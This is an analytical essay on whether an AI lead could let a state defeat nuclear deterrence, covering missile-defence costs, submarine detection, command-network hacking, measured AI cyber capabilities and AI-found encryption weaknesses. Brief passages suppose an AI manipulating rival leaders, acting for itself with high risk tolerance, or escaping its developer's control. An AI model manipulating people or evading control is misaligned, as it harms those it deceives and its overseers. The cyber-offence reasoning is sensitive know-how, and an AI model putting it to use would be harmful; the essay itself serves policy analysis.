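The numbers also weaken Pimpale's argument that AI could make interceptors cheaper than missiles, because that argument compares one interceptor with one missile. An orbital defense needs another 1,600 interceptors for every extra Hwasong-18 in a salvo. At Pimpale's hoped-for price of $100,000 each, those interceptors would cost $160 million, compared with $1 million for the missile. But at the cost per tonne of SpaceX's Starlink satellites, including launch, each interceptor and its supporting equipment would cost nearly $2 million, based on the study's assumed weight of about 600 kg.

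Pimpale can reply that a shield would only have to stop the missiles that a first strike had missed. Those missiles might be launched one at a time, and orbiting interceptors refill a gap in their coverage in about 200 seconds. Pimpale's proposed constellation of tens of thousands of interceptors might well stop a few missiles launched this way. It could not stop many solid-fuel missiles launched together from one area, so it would be safe to rely on only if the first strike had already destroyed nearly the whole arsenal.

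### Golden Dome and the $3.5 trillion figure

In 1961, the US Air Force set up a programme to develop space interceptors (FPRI, 2026), and President Reagan revived the idea in the 1980s. According to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Could Cost $3.6 Trillion* (2025), the Soviet Union worked out how to overwhelm Reagan's shield for 5 per cent of what it would cost. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a new attempt, now called Golden Dome, to defend against missiles from every kind of adversary.

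Winter-Levy says the United States is talking about spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The closest published figure is $3.6 trillion over 20 years, from Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute. If Winter-Levy's number comes from Harrison, it is the price of a much bigger system. According to the Association of Air Force Missileers, Harrison's report gives this price for a "robust all-threat defense", the strongest air and missile shield possible. In *Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit*, Harrison (2025) warned that Trump's promise of nearly 100 per cent effectiveness for $175 billion could only lead to disappointment.

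The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space interceptors would account for about 70 per cent of the purchase cost. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that CBO assumed 7,800 satellites, enough to engage ten missiles launched almost together. Without the space layer, the system would cost $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) notes that even the full system would probably fail to stop an all-out attack.

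The Pentagon estimates that its own plan will cost $185 billion over ten years, and the plan has become more modest. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes the stages that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, announced in September. The first, due in 2028, will connect existing defences to protect against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". A second, due in 2035, will add lasers or similar weapons and new sensors.

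Twelve contractors have passed the first of four tests in a contest to build space interceptors. That test took place on the ground, and flight tests begin in 2027. Guetlein has told Congress that the interceptors won't go into production if they are unaffordable. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported that in November the programme was still running on money committed for 2026, and that its deputy director denied that the lack of a new budget was slowing it down. *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) describes how the programme's price, partisan disputes and its association with Trump personally all threaten its future.

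The United States doesn't have a defense that could block Russian or Chinese retaliation, and it doesn't currently plan to build one. To build one, it would have to use an AI lead to expand the current project as well as speed it up.

### Ways around a shield

A country whose missiles can't get through defences can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone for attacking coasts, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Hypersonic gliders manoeuvre on the way to their targets. A "fractional orbital" weapon enters orbit and comes down before completing a full circle, so it can approach from an unexpected direction. Asia Business Daily reports a US intelligence forecast that China could have up to 60 such weapons by 2035, and Russia up to 12.

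Winter-Levy adds that agents could smuggle a small nuclear device into the enemy's territory ahead of time, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia to attack its airfields. A leader with superhuman AI might find ways to stop each of these threats. But satellites that intercept rockets can't stop a bomb in a shipping container, so the leader would need several new defences, all working at the moment of the attack.

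### Stopping the order to launch

An attacker could instead target nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that NC3 supports managing the forces, planning, monitoring threats, making decisions and passing on orders. Lalwani counts more than 150 American NC3 systems. They include satellites that detect the heat of a launch, radars, detectors for nuclear explosions, command posts on land and in aircraft, and the communications that connect them.

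AI might make it easier to track the mobile command posts or aim weapons at the warning satellites. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, but also the hardest to assess. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that the weapons themselves are simple and not on any network, so hackers would have to attack the systems that carry the launch orders. Pimpale doubts that anyone could simply switch those systems off. Software flaws found by AI might still let an attacker cause confusion or delay, and a ten-minute delay would give the first warheads time to arrive.

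Some parts of the network are much harder to disable. Nuclear states have buried some command bunkers about 700 metres down, where they could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon even if the attacker knew their location. The Earth's curvature hides command aircraft from distant radars. Separate networks use different frequencies and software, and some equipment may not be digital.

Other safeguards allow retaliation after the leaders are dead. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, the commander opens the letter, which may contain an instruction to retaliate. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if it detected that the national leadership was gone. Against forces like these, cutting communications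 could bring about the very launch that the attacker wanted to prevent. (Neither example is from China, which is the rival that matters most in the AI race.)

Hackers would also need to get into the networks well before the attack and stay there. If the rival found them, it might see the intrusion as the start of a war.

### Why 95 per cent is not enough

Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker can find each one with a probability of 95 per cent. If the ten searches are independent, the chance of finding them all is

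0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

There is a 40 per cent chance that at least one submarine escapes, possibly with 200 warheads. A missile defence that stopped 95 per cent of those warheads would still let ten through.

To have a 99 per cent chance of finding all ten, the attacker must have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one. If the attacker must also find 100 mobile launchers, with the same chance of finding each, the chance that at least one target survives goes back up to about one in ten.

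The searches may not be independent. If a single hidden flaw would make every search fail, the attacker might have a 95 per cent chance of finding all ten submarines and a 5 per cent chance of finding none. Complete success is then more likely than with independent searches, but failure is much worse because the whole fleet could retaliate.

The attacker cannot rehearse any of this properly. A navy can practise following individual submarines in peacetime, and a long record of success would be good evidence that its sensors work, but it cannot practise destroying every submarine, launcher and silo in the same few minutes. Hackers cannot test their software on the rival's real command network without risking discovery, so they have to use a model, which will be wrong wherever they have misunderstood the network. The rival may also be saving its best decoys for a war.

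This makes it hard to know how much to trust an AI's assurance. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and wonders whether the president would believe it. Suppose the system gives the attack a 99.9 per cent chance of success, but the president sees a one-in-ten chance that it has made a mistake that would ruin the plan. For the president, the chance of success is then no better than about 90 per cent, however high the system's own estimate. A more intelligent AI would help only if the president had good reason to trust it more.

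Leaders might also trust AI too much. Shanahan warns of "automation bias", the tendency to defer to machines, especially under stress and time pressure. Leaders might also read intelligence reports without knowing that AI had influenced them. Distrust of AI is therefore a weaker protection than it seems, particularly if years of good advice from AI have made leaders used to following it.

How much certainty an attacker needs also depends on what it is willing to lose. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would be of little use, since the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. American governments have long held that losing two cities is much better than losing 20, so the ability to destroy most of the enemy's weapons is worth having. Strategists call this view "damage limitation". Winter-Levy, who describes both positions,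 thinks that how much damage a country would accept is a political question that technology can't settle. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds, in a reply to a reader, that an authoritarian state would probably accept more risk than a democracy. An AI acting for itself, with no citizens to protect, might accept far more.

### Who expects deterrence to hold

| Source | Does nuclear deterrence survive a large AI lead? | What the answer depends on |
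|---|---|---|
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani (80,000 Hours) | Probably | Whether rivals can adapt as fast as AI improves |
| Goldstein and Salib | Unclear | Whether AGI can get at weapons that are simple, hidden and not connected to networks |
| Pimpale | Perhaps not, by the mid-2030s | Whether AI makes very large military projects cheap |
| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | Probably for China, but not in the long run for Russia or smaller nuclear states | Whether the threatened state has strong AI of its own |

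Pimpale disagrees with the others partly about physics. He argues that the obstacles to a first strike, from finding the submarines to stopping the surviving missiles, have protected deterrence because they are too expensive to overcome, not because overcoming them is physically impossible. This is convincing for radar satellites, which governments know how to build. It is less convincing for finding submarines in deep water or picking out warheads hidden among decoy balloons, because nobody has shown that either can be done at any price.

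Winter-Levy and Lalwani allow that a very fast takeoff could open a "window of vulnerability", but they expect even a government with new technology to need time for testing, planning and changing its procedures, especially when a mistake could mean losing several cities. A rival would see thousands of interceptors going into orbit and could react. But the rival might see nothing if the leader used better AI to analyse the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects. This seems the most dangerous case, though it would mainly threaten mobile launchers, because the existing data may contain very little about a quiet submarine.

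The forum essay's conclusion about China is consistent with the current state of the AI race. A country six to nine months behind can use its own AI to design decoys, build missiles faster and check its networks for flaws. Each improvement in its arsenal would give it time to make the next one. Russia has many more warheads than China but almost no capacity to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that it will keep falling further behind unless a country such as China supplies it with models and chips.

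The smaller nuclear states look weakest because they have fewer weapons to find, but Britain keeps all of its weapons on submarines, where they are hardest to find. North Korea has little of Russia's or China's technology, yet the American Physical Society group still expects US defences to remain poor against its missiles for 15 years. That forecast does not account for a large jump in AI, but it does show how much US defences would have to improve to stop even a very weak opponent's missiles.

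### Winning while the weapons stay in place

A country with an AGI lead might try to achieve its aims without disabling its rival's nuclear arsenal. Nuclear threats are believable only when a country's survival, or something close to it, is at stake. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. In conflicts like these, the side with better conventional forces can usually expect to win. A country that lost the AGI race might keep its own territory safe but lose most of its influence abroad, giving the winner subnuclear dominance.

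The leader could then push further, one small demand at a time, so that no single step would seem worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives the example of the United States building up overwhelming conventional forces around Taiwan while using propaganda to persuade China's elite that a war would be unwinnable. Deniable attacks on China's industry and research could widen the US lead.

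Making a series of demands is risky because nobody knows which one will lead to nuclear escalation. If each of 20 demands carried a 2 per cent risk of escalation, the risk over the whole series would be 33 per cent. The essay responds that a very capable AI might predict how rival leaders would react, or manipulate them. Such an AI might well out-argue a person who had no help, but leaders could check what they were told with their own AI systems, which they would have more reason to trust. It is unknown whether a weaker AI can protect someone from persuasion by a much stronger one.

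Economic exhaustion is slower. The cost of the arms race contributed to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which the United States never defeated in battle. A leader whose economy grew explosively could put a rival under much greater strain. Existing wealth gaps are discouraging for this strategy, though. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together are about 1,000 times richer than North Korea and still can't make it do much that it strongly opposes. That gap is ten times the threshold for a decisive advantage in Sytsma's economic model. But China supplies North Korea with food and coal, and a country that fell behind both AI powers might have no such protector.

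According to Winter-Levy, bargaining between nuclear states depends more on resolve than on strength, so it favours the side that cares more about the outcome. A weak state therefore has a good chance of resisting demands that threaten its government or territory, but little chance of preventing anything else.

### What the threatened country can do

The defender's obvious response is to build more warheads. This works well against a space-based shield, because a few extra missiles in one area force the leader to buy thousands of interceptors. It works less well against accurate missiles, which can destroy each additional silo with one or two warheads. Pimpale expects the defender to lose this arms race eventually if AI keeps making the leader's weapons cheaper.

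The country can also make retaliation quicker or more automatic. It can prepare to launch on warning, let more officers give the order, or build its own Dead Hand. Goldstein and Salib describe a nuclear stockpile hidden in a remote place and large enough that exploding it would cause a nuclear winter, a severe cooling of the climate. Missile defences would be useless against it because it would explode where it is stored. All these measures make an attack less attractive but an accidental nuclear war more likely. Even driving mobile launchers faster raises the risk of accidents.

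The rival could sabotage the AI lead itself by attacking data centres, interrupting the supply of chips or corrupting the leader's training data. Pimpale thinks this has to happen early, since after a certain point the leader already has the AI it needs. But early on, the rival will also be least sure that the danger is real. Katzke and Futerman argue that it might still risk a limited attack, hoping the war would stay limited, if the alternative was permanent insecurity. By their reasoning, the leader is safe from such an attack only if the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, doesn't know about the project, or thinks it can still win the race.

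The last option is a treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or the computing power each side uses for military research. Pimpale sees little reason for the leader to sign, because only the lagging country would benefit. Katzke and Futerman disagree, because the leader also risks war and losing control of its own AI. They think both sides would prefer mutual restraint if each could verify the other's compliance. They expect verification to work partly because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That is hard to believe in 2026, when the companies closest to building superintelligence also sell their models to the public.

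Interceptors are easier to count. From 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed it and the Soviet Union, later Russia, only limited defences against intercontinental missiles.

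## Measurements of AI in cyber attack and defence

A cyberweapon is software, so a country with better AI could have better cyberweapons within weeks, without building a factory or launching a satellite. Jim Mitre, a vice president of RAND, described the extreme case to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). AGI might become so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's defences that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the victim could not retaliate by cyber means. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a model that did the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers.

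The victim of a cyber strike would still have its missiles, aircraft and nuclear weapons. Unless the strike also disabled nuclear command, the attacker could gain at most dominance below the nuclear level. Even cyber retaliation is hard to rule out, because hackers can work from hijacked computers in other countries and keep offline copies of their tools.

### The jump in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies access, with up to $100 million of free use, so that they could repair their own software first.

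An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, for example by turning a crash into a way to run commands on the victim's computer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found much stronger evidence of progress in exploiting flaws than in finding them. It combined about fifteen sets of tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

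The seven-month figure measures how early the model arrived and doesn't show how far behind China was. But a single model from one company made a jump about as large as the whole American lead.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing had paid for a great deal of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE says some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

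The most informative case is curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose maintainers had reportedly already checked its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite security researchers but said it found no new kinds of flaw.

The main gain for an attacker would probably be speed. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the latest models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mythos Preview can often prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it, which saves experts from checking long lists of false alarms.

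### Tests with nobody defending

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Mythos Preview on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on these simulations and continued progress on shorter hacking puzzles. One simulation is the 32-step attack on a company network that the Chinese model Kimi K3 later got about halfway through. A commenter in dgavey's forum thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimated that taking over the whole network costs about $10,000. On another simulated network, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview succeeded in three out of ten attempts, and Epoch AI notes that every other model had failed all ten.

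Neither network had anyone defending it. In a list of limitations quoted by the same commenter, AISI says it did not set its security software to block attacks and did not deduct points for setting off alarms. The journalist Tom Quinn reports that AISI could not tell whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. A first strike depends on that ability, since an intruder who sets off alarms loses the element of surprise.

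In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would at first give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That was five months after the Mythos announcement. The companies test their models differently, but it seems unlikely that one laboratory could keep such an advantage to itself for years.

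Official warnings have become more urgent too. In June, intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-powered attacks could be months, not years, away, as NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reported. More than 100 companies gave a similar warning in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories have seen unreleased models, so their view deserves some weight, but it is a forecast, and several of them also sell cyber defences.

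### Weaknesses in the internet's encryption

Encryption keeps messages secret and lets computers verify each other's identity. Segal (2026), in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, explains that much of the internet relies on two systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Both depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, but a large quantum computer could. Governments and companies have therefore begun to replace them with "post-quantum" encryption based on different mathematics.

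AI began producing notable results in cryptanalysis over the summer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature system, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers replied that it would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical (Sabin, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, 2026).

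The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, issued a more serious warning two days later. It announced that AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting encryption now in use, and urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. On 5 December the companies gave their own account in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards. They are withholding their methods.

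Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had already confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and unrelated to the attack of 30 November (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to use it and thought it would remain "the domain of national security". The prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA that the risk could be serious but was not imminent, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

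Nobody has publicly named the affected algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the laboratories have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

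This is the clearest case so far of AI discovering something with obvious strategic value, and it came from private American companies that chose to report it.

### What a secret break would be worth

If a state secretly turned such a discovery into a working method for breaking encryption, the safest use would be to read other countries' messages, because the victims would notice nothing. The NSA says that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A break would make that data readable, and later upgrades could not protect the copies already taken.

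If the flaw also affected digital signatures, the state could forge them so that an enemy's computers would accept a malicious program as a genuine software update. That would be much more useful for a first strike than reading messages, but it would also be easier to detect. If the enemy discovered a single forged update, it might replace the whole system.

How long the secret would last depends first on how soon somebody else found the same thing. The American discovery stayed out of public view from the summer until December, although people at several companies and government agencies knew about it. But two laboratories had found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a rival at the same level would find them too. A reasonable first guess is that a rival six to nine months behind would need that long. It could take longer if the work requires a lot of computing power, of which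 China has much less. It could take much less time if China stole the work, which VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials fear.

Even a rival that learned of the weakness would need time to replace its encryption. The published timetables give some idea of how much:

| Who or what | When post-quantum encryption should be in place |
|---|---|
| About 70 per cent of British internet traffic | Already |
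| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 |
| Google | 2029 |
| US federal systems | 2030 (until this year, 2035) |
| Highest-priority British systems | End of 2030 |
| Equipment with encryption built in for life | Only when the owner replaces it |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the federal dates. A break would therefore lose its value sooner against some systems than others. Much web traffic is already safe from it, while an old radio or industrial controller might remain vulnerable for another decade. The cryptographer Matthew Green said in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

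A state that keeps an encryption weakness secret in order to exploit it also leaves its own side exposed. Its banks, hospitals and allies use the same encryption as the enemy, and it can't tell them all to upgrade without alerting the enemy too. In December the American government chose to warn everyone, but it may want more control over whether the next weakness is disclosed. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says the NSA is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography research. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency would see significant findings first, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all paused such work at its request.

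Even a complete and secret break of RSA would not expose all encrypted messages, because armed forces can deliver secret keys by hand and use them with AES, which does not depend on the same mathematics. A state that can read its enemy's orders also still needs forces to act on them. Britain and its allies read much of Germany's Enigma traffic for years and still had to fight the war to its end.

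### From a flaw to a military effect

Cyberattacks have rarely had the strategic effects that theorists have predicted for decades. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons: attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do, they work under complicated secrecy rules, and they cannot assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer thinks the shortage of experts has mattered most and AI will ease it more than the other two problems.

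An expert who has found a flaw still has a lot left to do before it can affect a war:

- Get in. The flaw has to be in a system that the attacker can reach, and military networks are often separate from the internet.
- Stay in. If the attack has to wait for a war, the intruder may have to remain hidden for months, through software updates and security checks.
- Understand the target. To disable an air-defence radar without merely crashing an office computer next to it, the attacker must know how that particular radar works and what its crew will do when it fails.
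- Strike at the right moment. The damage has to come just when troops or aircraft can take advantage of it, and dozens of separate intrusions may have to work within the same hour.
- Do damage that outlasts the repairs. Technicians can often restore wiped computers from backups within days, while a wrecked generator may take months to replace.

AI's speed could make attackers much more likely to stay hidden. Suppose that an attack requires access to 20 networks, and that the defenders of each one have a 5 per cent chance of finding the intruder in any month. If the preparations take six months, the chance that nobody finds the intruder is 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2 per cent. If AI cuts the preparations to a week, the chance rises to about 79 per cent. This assumes that a fast AI is no easier to notice than a patient human hacker, and AISI's results don't support that assumption because the scoring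 ignored alarms.

AI could also help attackers understand the target, for example by reading stolen manuals. But some of the information they need may exist only on the closed network or in the heads of its operators. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) argues that AGI is an information technology and can have a military effect only through hardware or infrastructure, such as a water plant, a pipeline or a fighter jet. Dumbacher also expects adversaries to repair the damage and respond.

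### Cyber operations in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the best available test of what cyberattacks add to a major war. Russia had skilled hackers and years of experience inside Ukrainian networks, and it chose when the war would start. In December 2015, hackers had cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches at substations by hand.

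The most successful attack came on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine. Hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that belonged to the American company Viasat and was used by the Ukrainian armed forces. The hackers had excellent access and timing, but Ukrainian commanders had other ways to communicate, and the first terminals for SpaceX's Starlink network arrived within days. In April, Russian hackers tried again to cut off electricity, and Ukraine said it stopped them.

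Long undetected access to a network did not guarantee a military result. In December 2023, hackers wiped thousands of computers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, after at least seven months inside its network. About 24 million customers lost service, many of them for days. A senior Ukrainian security official said the attack had little effect on military communications.

Russia's missiles did more lasting damage to Ukraine's power grid than its cyberattacks did. From October 2022, they destroyed large transformers, which take months to replace. In its work on AI and cyberattack, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cites an early study of the war by the political scientists Nadiya Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke, "Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's ...".

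The war in Ukraine counts against the cyber first-strike claim but does not refute it. Ukrainian defenders had been fighting Russian hackers since 2014 and had help from Western companies. Russian commanders also expected to win within days, so they may have wanted to capture the phone network in working order. Most importantly, Russia's cyberattacks were carried out by human teams, who could manage only a few large ones at a time.

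If Sulmeyer is right about experts, an AI-run campaign could do what the Russians did to Kyivstar to every phone company, railway and power company at once. The damage would also last longer, because a country has a limited number of technicians to repair it. A week without phones or electricity could help the attacker a lot at the start of an invasion of Taiwan if the invasion fleet was ready to sail that week, but it would help much less in a war that lasted for years.

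### When both sides search for the same flaws

Scholars have debated for decades whether cyber conflict favours the attacker, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that they tend to think it does. The usual reason is that an attacker needs only one flaw, while the defender has to protect everything. Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects AI to affect this balance more directly than the balance in other kinds of warfare, because AI is itself digital.

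Burdette and colleagues are fairly optimistic about defence. According to ScienceBlog, they argue that AI could write code with fewer flaws for attackers to find. If AI reduced the number of exploitable flaws from 3 in every 10,000 lines of code to 3 in every 100,000, a program with ten million lines would have 300 instead of 3,000.

That is still 300 more than an attacker needs, so it also matters who finds them first. Let the attacker find a share a of the flaws and the defender a share d, independently of each other, and let the defender repair everything it finds before the attacker can use it. The number left for the attacker is

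300 × a × (1 − d)

| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27 |
| 50% | 50% | 75 |
| 90% | 90% | 27 |
| 99% | 99% | 3 |
| 99% | 50% | About 150 |

Better tools for finding software vulnerabilities help the attacker while both sides search badly, but they help the defender once both search well, because few vulnerabilities remain to be found. War on the Rocks published a more general version of this idea, called "offensive-then-defensive scaling". The experience with curl is consistent with it, since even Mythos Preview found almost nothing in the code after several AI tools had searched it.

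The last row of the table shows the case that people worried about an AI lead have in mind. If the attacker's AI is much better than the defender's, even a good search by the defender leaves many flaws. But a defender with weaker AI can still catch up, because it can search its own source code, which the attacker may not have, and can keep searching for longer.

Project Glasswing was an attempt to give defenders a head start, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls "differential access". The open letter of August 2026 described a "defenders' window" for fixing weaknesses that had built up over years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). If Chinese models reach the same level about six months later, American companies have about six months to make those fixes.

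Glasswing could also give the United States an advantage in attack, because its participants could check their own products with Mythos Preview and Chinese companies could not. The advantage is reduced because much of China uses the same operating systems, browsers and open-source programs as other countries and can install the same fixes. Software that only China uses, including its military software, would not get these fixes.

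### Old equipment and new targets

Finding a software flaw protects a computer only once its owner installs the fix. Publishing a fix can temporarily raise the risk of attack, because attackers can compare the old software with the new to find the flaw. Mythos Preview is particularly good at turning a known flaw into a working attack, which makes delays in installing fixes more dangerous. Epoch AI concludes that if such abilities became widely available, software owners would have to install fixes much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

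Many organisations cannot update their old systems. Hospitals and power companies run machines that they cannot easily switch off, and some manufacturers no longer exist. In *Cyber chief* (2026), Britain's NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations open to AI that uncovers old weaknesses, and expected AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Better AI-written code will not help these organisations until they replace their old systems.

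The most important military systems may be better protected, because many are on isolated networks, which are much harder to access. Isolated systems can still be attacked, however. The Stuxnet worm, which came to light in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that had no connection to the internet, probably after getting in on a USB stick. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of how the plant worked, and Iran recovered and went on enriching uranium. Stuxnet is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could disable hundreds of isolated systems on the same day.

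AI also gives attackers a new target. According to ScienceBlog, Burdette and colleagues warn that an enemy who took over the AI system monitoring a network would have free access to the whole network. The country with the AI lead would probably use such systems most widely, which would make it the most exposed to this kind of attack.

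## Historical evidence: decisive weapons, failed ones and slow adoption

States have often gone to war with a large technical lead, and some won enormous victories, mostly over opponents who could not make comparable weapons. The table compares five cases.

| Case | The lead | How long it lasted | How the enemy reacted | What it won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain in Mexico and Peru, 1519–1572 | Steel, guns, horses and ocean-going ships, against none of these | Decades | The Incas learned to use captured horses and guns | Rule over two empires, with the help of local allies and epidemics |
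| Britain against China, 1839–1842 | Steam warships and better artillery | More than 50 years | China began serious rearmament only in the 1860s | Hong Kong, five open ports and a large payment |
| German V-weapons, 1944–1945 | About six years in ballistic missiles | Until Germany's defeat | Guns, fighters, deception, capture of launch sites | Nothing |
| The US nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949 | Sole possession of the atomic bomb | Four years | Spying and a crash programme | Perhaps Japan's surrender, but few concessions from Moscow |
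| The Gulf War, 1991 | 20 to 30 years, on Aschenbrenner's estimate | Iraq never caught up | Iraqi troops dug in, but badly | The liberation of Kuwait and inspections of Iraq's weapons programmes |

### The conquistadors

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few cannon. Two years later he held Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of several million people. Hendrycks and colleagues invoke this conquest as the precedent for sole possession of superintelligence.

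Hernán Cortés did not take Tenochtitlan with Spanish weapons alone. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove him out and killed several hundred of his men. He came back with tens of thousands of Tlaxcalan and other local soldiers who wanted to end Aztec rule, and by then smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population, including the new emperor. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro's 168 men captured the emperor Atahualpa in 1532, just as he was winning a civil war. The Incas rebelled four years later, and the Spanish did not take their last stronghold until 1572.

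Kokotajlo defended the comparison in a 2020 essay on Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. He pointed out that Albuquerque seized Goa and Malacca, two of the most important ports in the Indian Ocean, without disease weakening the defenders. On this reading, a small force with better technology and more experience can conquer a region by recruiting its enemy's enemies. An AI leader could do the same, since China and the United States both have rivals who might join a winning side.

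Opponents who had time to adapt did much better. Chinese fleets defeated the Portuguese off Guangdong in 1521 and 1522, and China then copied Portuguese cannon. In southern Chile, the Mapuche took up horses, killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and drove the Spaniards out of most Mapuche land around 1600.

Hariri and Wingender's *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816 2023* notes that scholars often cite superior arms as an important reason a few European countries came to dominate the world. The best evidence for this comes from the 19th century, when the gap was widest. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese and lost 48 men. But two years earlier, Ethiopia destroyed an Italian army at Adwa after buying tens of thousands of modern rifles from Europe.

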